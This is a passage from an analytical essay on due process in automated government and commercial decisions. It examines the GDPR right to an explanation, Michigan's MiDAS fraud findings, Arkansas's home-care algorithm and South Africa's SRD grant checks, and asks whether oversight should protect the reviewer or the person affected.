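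Montgomery sees the two defences as the same tactic, with an institution picking whichever one lets it say the decision was not its own. Two companies that each used one defence don't prove that. Austria's employment service is a better example, because it changed its account of its algorithm when people criticised it. The courts' response is more useful than the companies' motives. The tribunal looked at who had put the chatbot in front of customers, and Lin looked at what job employers had handed over, so neither had to decide whether the software "really" made a decision.

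### What answering requires

Knowing that the town is responsible is of little use to Calder if she can't get it to do anything. She needs notice that it has refused her and that a score played a part. She also needs reasons specific enough to dispute, a record of which data the town used and who did what with them, and an appeal to someone who can look at new evidence and change the result.

Much of the law on this is old. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required governments to give people notice and a hearing before cutting off their welfare payments. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, argues that agencies now keep the form of these protections without the substance, because notices give as their reason a code that nobody can contest, and appeals take place after the harm. It cites Omega Young, a cancer patient who lost her health cover when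 Indiana's automated system cut it off because she missed an appointment while in hospital, and who won her appeal the day after she died.

#### A reason for a refused phone contract

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, which lawyers often call the right to an explanation. The CJEU interpreted this right in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025. A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

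The court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The company might meet this requirement by saying how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must still show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

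Calder could have disputed a letter that said "with four emergency visits you would have scored 8, not 6". But a score depends on many facts, and the town could truthfully have given her a less useful explanation, such as "you would have scored 8 if you were 70". An explanation of this kind helps only if it covers facts that the town might have got wrong.

The remedy was also modest. An Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better explanation, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling. More than five years later, CK had a stronger right to an explanation of why the phone contract was refused, but still had no contract and no compensation.

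#### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud. When a claimant's records conflicted with an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

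The Contrarian reports that in a first review of about 22,000 cases the computer had decided alone, 93% of the system's accusations were wrong. Robert Charette gives the results of the full review in a 2018 article for *IEEE Spectrum*. Of 40,195 cases decided by the computer alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which a person had some part, 44% were wrong. The people involved may have had easier cases, so the difference doesn't measure how much they helped.

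The main failure was that the agency did not make sure people knew of the accusation in time to use their right of appeal. Many first heard of it when the agency took their money, usually after the deadline for an appeal had passed.

The agency stopped the automatic findings in 2015 and by 2017 had refunded about $21 million. People whose property it had seized sued for damages in 2015. The state argued for years that they couldn't sue, until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in their favour in July 2022. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, nine years after MiDAS started.

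#### Arkansas's home-care hours

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home help a disabled person should get. In January 2016 the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, saw her help fall from 56 hours a week to 32. According to Colin Lecher's 2018 report in *The Verge*, the assessor couldn't explain why.

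In some of these cases, no assessor could have given a good reason for the decision, because the software contained mistakes. It didn't count diabetes properly, and an error in how it coded cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. The mistakes were discovered because legal aid lawyers sued and the state had to explain the calculation in court. An ordinary appeal would probably not have revealed them, since the same program would have given Dobbs 32 hours again.

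In May 2018, more than two years after the cuts began, a state judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of the new rule or a proper chance to comment. The ruling was a remedy for people whose hours had fallen, but nobody had to prove that the formula was unfair. A state that followed the right procedure could have lawfully adopted a bad formula.

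#### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It is now R370 a month, and about eight million people receive it. Software checks each applicant against government databases and, since 2022, bank records.

Both checks produce serious errors. The databases can show people as employed or insured long after they have lost their jobs. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that 2.1 million applicants failed in the grant's first weeks because they appeared in the unemployment insurance database, and that the agency later said up to 85% of those refusals may have been wrong. That would be nearly 1.8 million people. The bank check counts any deposit as income. If a woman with no earnings receives R700 from her sister to buy school shoes for the sister's children, she is over the monthly limit of R624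 and loses the grant.

Applicants who appealed could not explain such a deposit, because the rules barred new evidence. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that campaigners say 99% of appeals fail and call this a red flag. A high failure rate is at least what one would expect from appeals based on the same data, but it doesn't show how many of the refusals were right.

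Two organisations sued in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down the automated checks and the rule that people could apply only online. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the judge, Twala (2025), held that "income" means money someone receives regularly from work, business or investments. The government had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. Twala fixed it by deleting "not" from the rule that applicants "may not" rely on new information.

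The judgment reports that approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new rules took effect in April 2022. But applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the share approved stayed at about 69%. Everyone had to apply again, under a lower income limit, and many people evidently didn't. The drop may be good evidence that the new process kept people from applying, but it isn't evidence that the software refused a larger share of applicants.

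The National Treasury argued that a grant on this scale needs checks against fraud, that no other method proves income as reliably, and that a narrower definition of income could raise the cost to R60 billion a year. Twala accepted that the risk of abuse was great, but not that the state could save money by excluding people who qualify. That seems right, even for a government that can't afford to pay everyone. It can set a lower income limit and defend it in public. If it instead rations the grant through a check that it knows to be faulty, people lose the grant because a database entry is out of date or a sister sent them money.

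The remedy has hardly begun to take effect. Twala refused the government's request for two years and gave it four months to produce plans for late payments and for raising the grant. He later allowed an appeal, which normally suspends such orders. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, more than four years after the April 2022 rules, and reserved judgment, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

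### Protecting the reviewer and protecting the decision subject

Most law and research on human oversight focuses on the reviewer, including what she must know, how much time she needs and whether she may say no. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that this is the wrong person to focus on. A judge or caseworker may exercise sound judgement while the person affected has no opportunity to understand, question or reshape the decision.

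The South African case supports Ji. Even a perfect reviewer with full authority and an hour for each file would have seen only a deposit of R700, because it was the applicant who knew about the shoes. Giving her the right to explain this does more than any amount of training for the reviewer, and it also improves the reviewer's work.

Ji also objects to the usual way of helping decision subjects, which is to tell them what they would have to change to get a different result. This advice takes the goal as given. If Calder's town told her that more emergency visits would raise her score, she could produce a letter from the hospital, but she couldn't argue that emergency visits are a poor measure of need because some people avoid hospital for fear of losing their parking space. In South Africa, the applicants did contest the terms by disputing what counts as income, but they needed two organisations,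 a team of lawyers and a constitution that guarantees social security to do it.

Relying on decision subjects to protect themselves also has this weakness. The Contrarian points out that the rules are enforced only when someone sues, and that the poor, sick and disabled people these systems harm most are the least able to sue. Someone who sleeps in her car may not open the letter in time to challenge a decision. A careful reviewer protects people who never complain, so one is still needed even if decision subjects have better rights.

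An institution can also use one person's complaint to correct other people's cases. When Calder's appeal reveals that the databases leave out a hospital, her town could give her the flat and close the file, or it could find everyone else who lives near the boundary, ask them about hospital visits and score them again. Michigan did something similar when it reviewed more than 62,000 old cases and returned money to people who had never gone to court.
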